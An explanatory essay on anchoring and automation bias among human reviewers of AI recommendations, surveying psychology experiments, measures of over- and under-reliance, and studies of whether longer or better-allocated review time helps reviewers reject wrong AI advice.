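# Anchoring bias in human oversight of AI decisions, and whether slowing reviewers down helps

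## What human reviewers of AI decisions do and how their reliance is measured

Software that monitors purchasing at a multinational company may scan tens of thousands of invoices a day and flag those with a high risk of fraud. Experts then review each flagged invoice, seeing both the paperwork and the software's assessment, and confirm or dismiss the flag. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show that even if the software flags only a small fraction of invoices, there can be too many for the experts to spend long on any one.

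Human oversight of AI here means that a person (the reviewer) must approve, change or reject an AI system's recommendation. Judges who see a computed risk score and physicians who see a computer's reading of a scan are both reviewers in this sense. Reviewers often shift their judgments toward the recommendation, and one proposed remedy is to slow them down.

The reviewer's job is to catch the system's mistakes. If the software judges 90 of 100 invoices correctly and an expert reviewer accepts all 100 verdicts, the company ends up with the same 90 correct decisions it would have had without the reviewer. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) use the word complementarity for cases where the final decisions are better than they would be with no human involved. To achieve this, the reviewer needs some ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones.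 For example, a reviewer who remembers a past dispute with a supplier knows something the software may not.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring happens when a first value or answer pulls a later judgment toward it. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described the best-known demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether a quantity, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than that number. Subjects then estimated the quantity themselves. According to Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, the experimenters had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who started from 10 and 45 percent among those who started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did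 not reduce the effect.

A person's own unfinished reasoning can also act as an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 for the first group and 512 for the second, while the correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted the result upward, but not by enough. So a reviewer's first impression of a case can act as an anchor, just as a machine's recommendation can.

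It is unclear how closely the wheel resembles an AI recommendation. The wheel's number carries no information about African countries, so any influence it has on the answer is an error. A recommendation from a fairly accurate system does carry information, and Collins argues that following it is not in itself a bias, even when it is wrong. A buyer who starts from the sale price of the house next door and adjusts for the extra bedroom is also anchoring, and sensibly. If Collins is right, reviewers' movement toward the AI's answer does not by itself prove bias. They would have to move further than the system's accuracy justifies, which is much harder to establish.

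Automation bias is the tendency to favor an automated system's output over other evidence, including contrary evidence. Researchers studied it in aviation and health care well before the current generation of AI. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, includes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, as when an expert relying on fraud software overlooks a bad invoice. In a commission error, the expert follows the software's wrong verdict even though the paperwork contradicts it. A related problem is complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine that seems reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*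 (2010), a review of empirical studies, links complacency to heavy workloads, in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

Anchoring and automation bias overlap, and Rastogi and colleagues note that earlier researchers treated anchoring on AI output as a part of automation bias. Anchoring pulls a person toward whatever answer they start from, even if it is a colleague's guess or a random number. Automation bias comes from the authority a person gives to a machine, so it can operate even when the machine's output arrives last. For example, an expert might decide that an invoice is genuine, then see that the software has labeled it fraud and give way against the evidence. This is automation bias, because anchoring would have held her to her own first answer.

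In AI-first review, the reviewer sees the AI's advice before recording an answer. Anchoring and deference to the AI's authority then push the reviewer in the same direction, and an observer cannot easily tell them apart. In AI-second review, the reviewer sees the advice only after answering, so it cannot anchor that first answer, but the AI's authority is unchanged. A remedy for one influence may therefore do little about the other.

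### Four outcomes, and the trouble with agreement

A reviewer can fail in two ways when accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe behavior. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, separate reliance from trust because the wish to save time or reduce workload also affects whether people rely on a system. For example, an expert can distrust the software and still click "confirm" because the queue is long.

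The table below gives invented counts for two reviewers who each check 100 invoices. The software is right about 90 of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, accepted | 88 | 81 |
| Advice right, rejected (under-reliance) | 2 | 9 |
| Advice wrong, accepted (over-reliance) | 2 | 9 |
| Advice wrong, rejected | 8 | 1 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Correct final decisions | 96% | 82% |

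The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer's final decision matches the AI's recommendation. Suppose a company's software makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and two reviewers each have an agreement rate of 90 percent. Reviewer A catches eight of the ten errors, while Reviewer B accepts nine recommendations in ten whether they are right or wrong. The company would get better decisions from the software alone than from B, since accepting every recommendation would give 100 percent agreement and 90 percent accuracy.

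Under the definitions that Schoeffer and colleagues set out, final accuracy equals the AI's own accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects wrong advice, minus the share in which the reviewer rejects right advice. For A that is 90 + 8 − 2, and for B it is 90 + 1 − 9. An agreement rate of 90 percent fixes the number of rejections at ten but doesn't determine which ten, so accuracy could be anywhere from 80 to 100 percent. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example with a wider range, in which an AI is right 66.7 percent of the time and people follow it 66.7 percent of the time. Their decisions could be correct in every case or in only a third of them.

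Accuracy alone can also mislead in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system whose accuracy the researchers had set at 75 percent. Some participants saw only the system's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data, with a written explanation for each. Participants who saw the richer display were more accurate (66.9 percent, compared with 61.8 percent), but this difference alone does not show that the extra detail made them better at judging the advice.

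People with the richer display accepted right advice more often (77.4 percent, against 67.8) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.4 percent, against 43.8), although across all the conditions the differences on wrong advice could have been due to chance. Mostly they just agreed with the AI more, which raised their accuracy because the AI was right three times in four. Across the whole experiment, participants rejected right advice in 20.8 percent of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so they were about 11 points less accurate than the AI on its own. Everyone had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, so the experiment can't show what effect the wait had.

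*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating people's responses to correct and incorrect AI output separately. If a delay only makes reviewers more inclined to reject AI output, it will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. A researcher who counts only the errors caught will miss that increase and judge the delay a success.

### Probe trials and first answers

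To fill in the table, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong and have enough wrong ones to count. They can get both from probe trials, which are experimental cases with deliberately wrong AI advice, used to see whether the reviewer departs from it.

Rastogi and colleagues measured reliance with a task in which 47 online workers predicted whether a student would pass or fail a course while seeing a statistical model's prediction. The workers first practiced on 15 students and saw the correct answer after each one, so that they would have some knowledge of their own to compare with the model's prediction. Eight of the 36 test cases that followed were probes, in which the researchers reversed a correct prediction that the model had made with middling confidence. The errors had to be ones that a trained worker could notice, because a worker who agrees with an undetectable error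 may simply lack knowledge.

The method has drawbacks. Too many obvious errors would have led the workers to stop trusting the model, so the researchers limited the reversals to eight. Even so, the reversals and the model's ordinary mistakes together meant that the predictions on the screen were right only 58.3 percent of the time, while the researchers had told the workers to expect 85 percent. Few organizations would knowingly run a system like that. Probes also detect only over-reliance, so an experiment needs ordinary cases with right advice to detect under-reliance. And disagreement on a probe does not show how the worker reached the decision. Collins points out that a person who starts from the AI's answer and adjusts away from it is doing something different from a person who defers unless there is a clear reason not to, but a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish the two.

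Another way to see past agreement is to ask for the reviewer's own answer first. If an expert had already decided that an invoice was fraudulent and the software then concurs, their agreement says nothing about influence. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition. They define the level of reliance as the probability that the person goes with the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own:

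reliance level = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise excludes cases where the first answer already matches the advice. Two simpler measures also depend on a first answer, but neither shows whether the person was right to change it. The switch fraction is how often people change their initial answer after seeing the advice. Weight of advice is how far people move a numerical estimate toward the advice, as a share of the initial gap. A claims assessor who first puts the damage at $1,000, sees an AI estimate of $2,000 and settles on $1,500 has moved halfway, for a weight of 0.5.

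Guo and colleagues split the shortfall from ideal performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The invented reviewers A and B accept advice equally often, so they differ in discrimination. Extra time could in principle reduce either loss, but only better discrimination lets a reviewer catch more errors without rejecting more good advice.

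Researchers who study reliance now usually ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or related quantities, and 20 of them did this. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real workplaces have no such step, and that the first answer may become an anchor for the second. Requiring a first answer is also one proposed way to slow reviewers down, so a researcher who uses it to measure reliance has already changed the behavior under study. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were laypeople.

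All of these measures require a recommendation that the reviewer can accept or reject and a correct answer to compare it with. They work for a flagged invoice but poorly for a long AI-written report, where a reviewer may keep one paragraph and rewrite the next. For such reports, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's output the reviewer adopts, for example by counting words or suggestions. Most of the evidence on time and anchoring comes from the simpler accept-or-reject tasks.

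### Ways of slowing a reviewer down

Cognitive forcing is the general name for any design that makes the reviewer think before accepting advice. Some designs rely on a forced delay, a rule that keeps the reviewer from seeing the advice, or from moving on, until a set time has passed. When the total time for review is limited, there is also the problem of time allocation, or deciding how many seconds each case gets. Four time-based interventions recur in the research:

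- A minimum time with the advice on screen keeps the reviewer on each case for a set number of seconds, like the 20-second rule in the used-car experiment.
- A delay before the advice appears leaves the reviewer alone with the case for a while, an approach that Park and colleagues tried in 2019.
- A required first answer makes the reviewer record a decision before seeing the advice, which turns AI-first review into AI-second review.
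- Extra time for doubtful cases gives the reviewer longer on recommendations in which the AI system has low confidence and less time on the rest.

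## Why a recommendation pulls judgment toward it, and what extra time could change

All four interventions are based on the assumption that time weakens the pull of a recommendation. Whether it does depends on what causes anchoring, which psychologists still dispute. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes anchoring as one of the best-established effects in psychology but says nobody completely understands why it occurs. Some explanations imply that reviewers given more time will move further from a wrong recommendation. Another implies that extra time helps little unless reviewers use it to look for reasons to disagree.

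### Stopping too soon

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the anchor and adjust, but not far enough. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, concluded that people fall short because they stop at the first value that seems plausible, unless they are able and willing to search for a better one. For example, someone estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest might start from 212°F, the boiling point at sea level, and work downward because she knows water boils at a lower temperature at altitude. If anything between 150°F and 190°F seems plausible to her, she stops at 190°F, although the middle of that range would be a better guess.

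The case for extra time is that a person in a hurry is less able to keep searching. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, review earlier experiments in which time pressure, mental load and alcohol made people adjust less from the anchor. How far people adjusted also correlated with their need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

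However, an AI recommendation is an outside anchor, and it is unclear whether people adjust from those. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2001) found signs of adjustment only when people had generated the anchor themselves, as with the boiling point of water at sea level. When participants described how they had reached an answer, they mentioned adjusting only from self-generated anchors. In two further experiments, some participants nodded, to make them readier to accept a value, and others shook their heads, to make them readier to reject one. Those who nodded gave answers closer to the anchor, but again only when they had generated it themselves.

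The same two psychologists kept this limit in their later work. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) they concluded that uncertain anchors from an external source do not trigger adjustment, and in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005) they reported that paying people for accuracy and warning them about anchoring helped only with self-generated anchors. If they are right, the theory that most clearly supports extra time does not apply to a reviewer who reads an AI's verdict. Rastogi and colleagues nevertheless cite Epley and Gilovich to support giving reviewers more time.

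Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) disputed the limit. In their experiments, people who wanted to be accurate adjusted further from an anchor that someone else had supplied, as long as they knew which way to move. A person who can't tell whether the true value lies above or below the anchor may move up, then back down, and finish near the start, which would look like no adjustment. A reviewer who doubts a yes-or-no recommendation can move in only one direction, so on this view she should be able to adjust away from it.

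There is some direct evidence that time matters. *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences* (2019) describes an experiment in which people rated the pleasure in 21 scenarios after receiving a high or a low anchor. Those under time pressure took 14 seconds on average, compared with 18 for those without it, and the anchor had a significant effect only on the hurried group. This four-second gap is close to what a forced delay might add, though inferring feelings is a very different task from checking an invoice.

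The broader evidence that adjustment depends on mental resources has held up less well. For *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, the replication atlas kept by FORRT, an open-science group, lists one failed attempt to repeat the 2006 findings, which concerned forewarning, and one with mixed results. The mixed one, by Röseler and colleagues in 2024, found strong anchoring effects, but according to its title, need for cognition, cognitive load and forewarning do not moderate them. Norris (2019) repeated the forewarning experiment with three samples of about 200 people each, compared with 48 in the original, and found no consistent sign that a warning increases adjustment. None of these replications varied time, but if mental load doesn't reduce adjustment, there is less reason to expect that relieving time pressure will increase it.

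### Stopping early to save time

Lieder and colleagues offer a different reason for the early stop. In their model, a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate. She is more likely to make the change if the new value is more probable than the old one, given what she knows. After enough of these steps the estimate is correct on average and the starting point no longer matters. But each step takes time, so the model has her choose the number of steps that makes this total as small as possible:

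total cost = expected cost of the remaining error + number of steps × cost of the time per step

The best number of adjustments turns out to be very small, so the final estimate stays close to the anchor. The theory is called resource-rational because it treats this bias as a result of making the best use of limited time. In Epley and Gilovich's account, people stop adjusting once they reach a plausible value, whereas in this model they match their effort to the stakes. The model applies to anchors from any source, including AI recommendations.

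The same group tested the idea in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). Online participants studied ten past departure times of a bus and then predicted when it would leave on other days. In some rounds they lost 30 points per second, and in some they lost 10 points per unit of error. There was no deadline or minimum time. Starting from their own guess, participants moved 50.7 percent of the way to the correct answer in rounds without a time penalty and 31.0 percent in rounds with one.

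In a second experiment, participants were given an anchor time and had to say whether the bus would leave before or after it before making each prediction. The table shows how far the 43 participants in the analysis moved from the anchor toward the correct answer.

| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time cost nothing | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Time cost points | 24.5% | 32.0% |

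People adjusted further from an anchor when they lost little by taking more time, even if someone else had given them the anchor, which supports slowing reviewers down. A forced delay can also reduce what a reviewer gives up by thinking. If she can't move on and has nothing else to do, she loses nothing by using the time to think. But if she can answer an email while the timer runs, thinking about the invoice still takes time away from that.

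The table also gives two reasons for caution. Even when time was free and errors were penalized, participants covered less than half the distance, so time reduced the anchor's pull but didn't remove it. Penalizing errors increased adjustment about as much as making time free did, so a company could perhaps get a similar benefit without a timer by checking a sample of its reviewers' decisions and holding reviewers accountable for mistakes.

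*Pause before action* (2025) applies the same model to a short wait. Its simulated people judge whether black squares fill more than half of a grid, starting from a guess near 50 percent and improving it in small steps. This models someone thinking alone. A reviewer who starts from a wrong recommendation must adjust further to reach the right answer, and she may also believe the recommendation is probably right.

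### Remembering the wrong evidence

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, doubted that adjustment could account for most anchoring. If people adjust only until they reach the range they find plausible, they must start outside it. Yet plausible anchors also affect estimates. In a well-known experiment with a house listed at $74,900, researchers used believable prices of $65,900, $71,900, $77,900 and $83,900 as anchors, and estimates followed them. AI recommendations are usually plausible too, so the same objection applies to explaining their influence by adjustment.

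Their alternative is selective accessibility, in which the anchor changes what comes to mind. Suppose someone is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. According to the theory, he tests whether the price could be 40,000 by looking for knowledge that fits, such as the high prices of a Mercedes or a BMW. Expensive cars then come to mind most easily when he makes his own estimate, so his figure is too high. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016) cites supporting evidence that people recognized words associated with luxury cars faster after comparing the average car price with a high anchor.

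Strack and Mussweiler's first experiment tested whether the number alone could explain anchoring. They asked 32 students whether a landmark measurement, such as the height of the Brandenburg Gate, was more or less than a high anchor (150 meters) or a low one (25 meters). The students then estimated either the same measurement or a different one, such as the gate's width. The high-anchor group's estimates were 1.75 standard deviations above the low-anchor group's for the same measurement, but only 0.24 above for the different one. If the number alone were responsible, 150 should have raised the width estimates as well. The difference is large, though each condition had only about eight students.

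Suppose an expert sees that the software has labeled an invoice as fraud. She reads the paperwork to see whether it could be fraud, and notices the round total and the unfamiliar bank account more than the delivery note that matches the order. Another 15 seconds of reading this way may only turn up more signs of fraud, so selective accessibility gives little reason to expect that time alone will help. Early experiments fit this prediction. They mostly found that payment, warnings and time pressure did not change the effect of anchors supplied by someone else. Lieder and colleagues describe these results as a main reason psychologists had looked for a mechanism other than adjustment.

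The remedy that follows from selective accessibility is to consider the opposite, by listing reasons the anchor might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this on 60 car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought them a ten-year-old Opel with a small dent and asked whether it was worth repairing. He mentioned to some that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and to others about 5,000. An independent expert had valued it at between 3,300 and 4,500. Half of the participants had to argue against the experimenter's figure before giving their own, and his figure influenced them less than it influenced the other half.

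The paper also recounts an earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson. Participants compared the probability of a Republican victory in the next presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number, then estimated that probability. Listing a reason that contradicted the anchor eliminated the bias. People who listed a reason that agreed with the anchor remained biased, as did people who listed none. Those who listed an agreeing reason had also stopped to think, so what they thought about mattered more than the pause.

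The theories are compatible, and *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* argues that both processes occur. There may be others too. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* proposes that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme, and reports that people adjusted less after considering whether an outcome would fall within a small distance of the anchor. What reviewers should do during a delay depends on which process is at work. If they stop adjusting too soon, an empty wait may be enough. If the recommendation has changed which evidence they notice, they need a task, such as writing down one reason why the AI could be wrong.

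### Experts anchor too

Professional reviewers aren't immune to anchoring, and the experiment with house prices is the classic evidence. Experienced estate agents inspected the house and received the information that agents normally use, including the prices of neighboring properties. Their appraisals still differed by more than $7,000, almost 10 percent of the house's value, depending on the listing price they had seen. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, adds that the students in the experiment admitted that the listing price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it. A company therefore can't find out by asking its reviewers whether they anchor.

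It is less clear how much expertise helps. Requarth writes that the agents anchored just as heavily as the students, whereas Lieder and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that expertise reduces anchoring but doesn't eliminate it. They also mention a 1996 study in which people who knew about the quantity in question were immune. Strack and Mussweiler's theory can explain this. A person who already knows that the Mississippi is 2,350 miles long doesn't need to search her memory for evidence, which is the step that an anchor distorts. Similarly, an expert who knows that a supplier closed last year can immediately dismiss the software's verdict on its invoice, but twenty years of general experience with invoices may not protect her from anchoring.

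Anchoring affects judges too. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack (2004), in *Anchoring effect*, describe a study in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand for either 34 or 12 months for the same crime. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer, even though the prosecutor was openly played by a computer science student. In another experiment, which Requarth recounts, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and those who rolled higher numbers gave longer sentences.

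Numbers from dice or a wheel of fortune carry no information, so the lawyers' shift toward the dice roll must be an error. The agents' shift may be partly justified, because a listing price usually reflects knowledge of the market. An AI recommendation is more like the listing price, so we can't call a reviewer biased without knowing how much weight the recommendation deserves.

### How much weight the advice deserves

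Rastogi and colleagues give a formula for this. It uses odds, which state how many times more likely one answer is than the other. For a reviewer who must choose between two answers, it reads:

final odds = (evidence odds)^α × (advice odds)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The evidence odds come from the case, the advice odds from the AI's recommendation, and the prior odds from what the reviewer believed before seeing either. She picks whichever answer the final odds favor. If all three exponents equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine evidence, and the reviewer is unbiased. Anchoring occurs when β, the exponent on the advice odds, is above 1, which gives the advice more weight than it deserves. As β grows, the reviewer agrees with the AI more often, until she always does. Confirmation bias occurs when γ, the exponent on the prior odds, is above 1, which gives too much weight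 to what she already believed. Rastogi and colleagues represent selective accessibility with the exponent on the evidence odds, although Strack and Mussweiler had proposed it as the cause of anchoring.

Suppose the software labels an invoice as fraud. The reviewer had no opinion beforehand, so the prior odds are 1 to 1, and the paperwork favors the invoice being genuine by 3 to 1. Whether she should accept the label depends on the software's accuracy. If it is right 85 percent of the time, whether or not the invoice is fraudulent, the label alone puts the odds of fraud at 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.67 to 1. If it is right 60 percent of the time, those odds are 1.5 to 1.

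| | Reviewer told that the AI is 85% accurate | Reviewer who knows that it is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Advice odds | 5.67 to 1 for fraud | 1.5 to 1 for fraud |
| Evidence odds | 3 to 1 against fraud | 3 to 1 against fraud |
| Final odds without bias (β = 1) | 1.89 to 1 for fraud | 2 to 1 against fraud |
| Correct response to the advice | Accept | Reject |
| Accepts the advice if β is above | 0.63 | 2.71 |

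The reviewer who believes the 85 percent figure should accept the verdict, and no bias is involved. The other reviewer should reject it. She would accept it only if her β were above about 2.7, since 1.5 raised to that power is about 3. If she is that strongly anchored, both reviewers click "confirm" on the same invoice with the same paperwork, and an observer who sees only their decisions can't tell which of them is biased.

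The formula assumes that the evidence and the advice are independent given the true answer, but the software's advice is usually based on the same paperwork the reviewer sees. If the same suspicious total influences both the reviewer and the software, multiplying the odds counts it twice. A reviewer who allows for this overlap should give the advice less weight than the table implies, so the unbiased value of β may be below 1.

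### Is it a bias to follow credible advice?

Collins makes essentially this objection to Rastogi and colleagues, who treat the agreement rate in their experiments as a measure of anchoring bias. A participant who believed the stated accuracy of 85 percent, which the practice cases bore out, was in the position of the first reviewer in the table. Collins compares this to a child who says that a coin is normal and then flips two heads. A parent who trusts the child has little reason to change her mind. Similarly, a few odd-looking predictions shouldn't destroy a participant's confidence in an AI with a good record. In Collins's view, the recommendation is better described as a prior belief, updated as evidence comes in, than as an anchor.

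Participants with more seconds per case departed more often from wrong advice, as one would expect from unbiased people who had read further. This does not show that the hurried participants gave the advice too much weight, even though its stated accuracy was the same throughout, because extra time also changes the evidence. With 10 seconds, a participant may have read enough to put the odds at 3 to 1 against the AI. With 25 seconds, she may reach 6 to 1, which outweighs 5.67, and she will change her answer even though β was 1 all along.

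In the dice experiment, the roll influenced the lawyers even though they had no reason to give it any weight. A number can therefore influence people beyond the information it carries, and nothing suggests that this extra influence vanishes when the number is informative. So a reviewer may give an AI's recommendation more weight than it deserves. Collins is right that agreement alone can't prove this, but that doesn't mean it isn't happening.

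Researchers could look for the excess by changing the order of review. The formula multiplies the odds, so their order doesn't affect the result. An unbiased reviewer should therefore reach the same decision in AI-first and AI-second review. If decisions on identical cases depend on the order, something other than information is influencing them. That could be the AI's answer, but in AI-second review the reviewer's own first answer could also be the anchor. Researchers could also vary the accuracy that reviewers expect of the AI and see whether their reliance changes by as much as the formula requires.

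The right remedy depends on why a reviewer follows the AI. If she accepts a wrong verdict because she trusts a false accuracy figure, she needs the true figure, which is easier to provide than a delay on every case. If she has read too little of the paperwork, more time should help. If she gives the AI's advice too much weight, she may need to answer before seeing it or to argue against it. If her trust is justified, an intervention that makes her discount the AI will make her decisions worse. Collins thinks people more often rely on AI too little than too much.

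### When slower review pays

Whether or not the pull counts as a bias, a company can work out when weakening it will improve decisions. Let p be the AI's accuracy. Rastogi and colleagues express the accuracy of the final decisions in terms of how often the reviewer agrees with right advice and how often with wrong advice:

final accuracy = p × (agreement with right advice) + (1 − p) × (1 − agreement with wrong advice)

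This is equivalent to the accuracy formula from Schoeffer and colleagues, but it uses agreement instead of rejections. (When Rastogi and colleagues restate it with review time included, the printed version omits the "1 minus" in front of agreement with wrong advice. Read literally, it would count accepted mistakes as correct decisions.)

Suppose that slower review lowers both agreement rates. Less agreement with wrong advice adds correct decisions, in proportion to the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. Less agreement with right advice removes them, in proportion to the share in which it is right. Slower review therefore raises accuracy only if

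(1 − p) × (fall in agreement with wrong advice) > p × (fall in agreement with right advice)

When Rastogi and colleagues raised the time per case from 10 to 25 seconds, agreement with wrong advice on their probe trials fell by 19 percentage points. The table shows what a fall of that size would mean for 1,000 cases at three levels of AI accuracy.

| AI accuracy | Wrong recommendations | Extra mistakes caught | Largest tolerable fall in agreement with right advice |
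|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 76 | 12.7 points |
| 85% | 150 | 28.5 | 3.4 points |
| 95% | 50 | 9.5 | 1.0 point |

At 95 percent accuracy, the slower reviewers catch between nine and ten more mistakes per thousand cases. But if their agreement with correct recommendations falls by one percentage point, they wrongly reject 9.5 more of them, which cancels the benefit. A small increase in general suspicion could easily cause a drop that large. With a 60 percent accurate system, agreement could fall much further before the benefit disappeared, because there are more mistakes to catch and fewer correct recommendations to reject.

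The 19-point figure is probably optimistic for real work, because it comes from probe trials with errors that a trained participant could notice. A very accurate system may make subtler mistakes, and reviewers would then catch fewer of them in the extra seconds. If the system were 85 percent accurate and agreement with wrong advice fell by only 10 points, agreement with right advice could fall by only about 1.8 points before the delay did more harm than good.

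The rule also counts every error equally, but paying a fraudulent invoice may be much worse than delaying a genuine one by a day. If a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the tolerable fall is ten times as large, or 10 points for a system that is 95 percent accurate. Slower review can therefore be worthwhile even when it lowers the share of correct decisions, if the mistakes it prevents are costly enough.

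Since the room for lost agreement shrinks quickly as the AI's accuracy rises, it makes sense to spend review time where the AI is least reliable. Rastogi and colleagues derive a policy for dividing a fixed amount of time this way. They assume that extra time makes final decisions more accurate when the AI has low confidence and less accurate when it has high confidence. Under that assumption, the best plan is to give high-confidence cases the minimum time and divide the rest among the low-confidence ones. They add that the minimum should be above zero in case the AI's confidence does not match how often it is right. Even with that safeguard, the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence get the least review time.

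## Experiments that change how many seconds a reviewer has

Giving doubtful cases more time makes sense only if the extra seconds make people more likely to reject wrong advice. Rastogi and colleagues tested both ideas in two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They say they were the first to test time as a remedy for anchoring on an AI's recommendation. Other researchers have given people less time and checked whether hurry makes them rely on the AI more.

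### Ten seconds or twenty-five

The first experiment used the task described earlier, in which 47 workers predicted whether students would pass a course. They saw ten facts about each student, such as past failures, absences and weekly study hours. In a short pilot, people seemed to need about 10 seconds for a case, and 25 seconds seemed to be enough, so the researchers set limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds.

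The experiment had 36 test cases in four blocks of nine. Each block included two of the eight probe trials and had one time limit for all its cases. All the workers saw the same cases in the same order, but the order of the time limits varied at random from worker to worker. One worker might have 10 seconds for a case while another had 25, so neither hard cases nor growing fatigue can explain a difference in results between the time limits.

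Workers rejected the wrong advice on probe trials 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent of the time when they had 25. A straight line fitted to all four time limits rises by about 1 percentage point per second, or about 15 points between the shortest limit and the longest.

On the 28 ordinary cases, workers disagreed with the model about 10 percent of the time, whatever the time limit. This suggests that longer limits didn't make workers more suspicious of the model in general. But the model must have been wrong on 7 of these cases for the predictions on the screen to be right 58.3 percent of the time. Workers rejected only about three of the 28 predictions, so they can't have caught even half of the mistakes, and there is no sign that longer limits helped.

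Rastogi and colleagues infer that the workers knew no more about these cases than the model did. If so, extra seconds helped people notice errors that the researchers had chosen to be noticeable, and did little about the errors the model made on its own. (Collins finds the 10 percent figure so low that he suspects a mistake in the chart.)

### Doubts about the first result

The 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.001 to 0.018 per second, which is a rise of 1.5 to 27 percentage points over 15 seconds. The lower end would be too small to matter to most companies, and the upper end would be a large improvement. Each worker saw only two probe trials at each time limit, so there were 94 answers per limit. The rise from 48 to 67 percent therefore amounts to about 18 more rejections.

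Collins adds that the researchers did not register their analysis in advance or publish their data. There are many ways to test whether time affects agreement, and he points out that other methods might have given a different result. This is a serious worry because the interval is so close to zero.

Another problem is that the researchers told the workers the model was 85 percent accurate. On the full test set it was right 66.5 percent of the time, even before the researchers reversed any predictions. They defend the gap as realistic because a system can perform worse on new cases than on the ones its developers used to measure it, which does happen. But a reviewer who has worked with a system for months has probably noticed how often it fails, and may already be rejecting the errors that these workers needed 25 seconds to reject.

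Another problem is that the time limit was also a minimum. Workers had to answer before the time ran out, and they couldn't move on until it had. Someone with 25 seconds therefore had longer to read than someone with 10, but also had to stay on the case for the full 25 seconds even if she had already made up her mind. In a closing survey, 15 of the 47 said they had frequently used all the time available, 24 said occasionally, and 8 said rarely or never.

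The usual proposal sets only a minimum review time. If a company's reviewers can take as long as they like over an invoice and choose to take 10 seconds, making them wait for 25 is different from giving 25 seconds to someone who was running out of time at 10. The experiment resembles the second situation at least as much as the first, and it can't show how much of the improvement came from enforced waiting and how much from relieving time pressure.

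### Dividing a fixed amount of time

Even if extra seconds help, a company can't give every case more of them without hiring more reviewers. Rastogi and colleagues therefore consider a reviewer who has *T* seconds in total for *N* cases, and ask how to divide the seconds so that as many final decisions as possible are correct.

Ideally, the extra time would go to the cases where the AI is wrong, but nobody knows in advance which those are. The researchers use the AI's confidence as a substitute. Their model produces a probability for each answer, and they sort the cases into two groups according to the probability of the answer it prefers. Every low-confidence case gets *t*L seconds and every high-confidence case gets *t*H. The budget then requires that

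(share of low-confidence cases) × *t*L + (share of high-confidence cases) × *t*H = *T* / *N*

Their Proposition 1 is the plan already described, in which *t*H is the shortest time the company will allow and the low-confidence cases share the rest. Suppose a reviewer has 2,000 seconds for 100 invoices and the software has low confidence in 20 of them. If the minimum is 10 seconds, the 80 high-confidence invoices take 800 seconds. That leaves 1,200 seconds for the 20 low-confidence invoices, or 60 seconds each.

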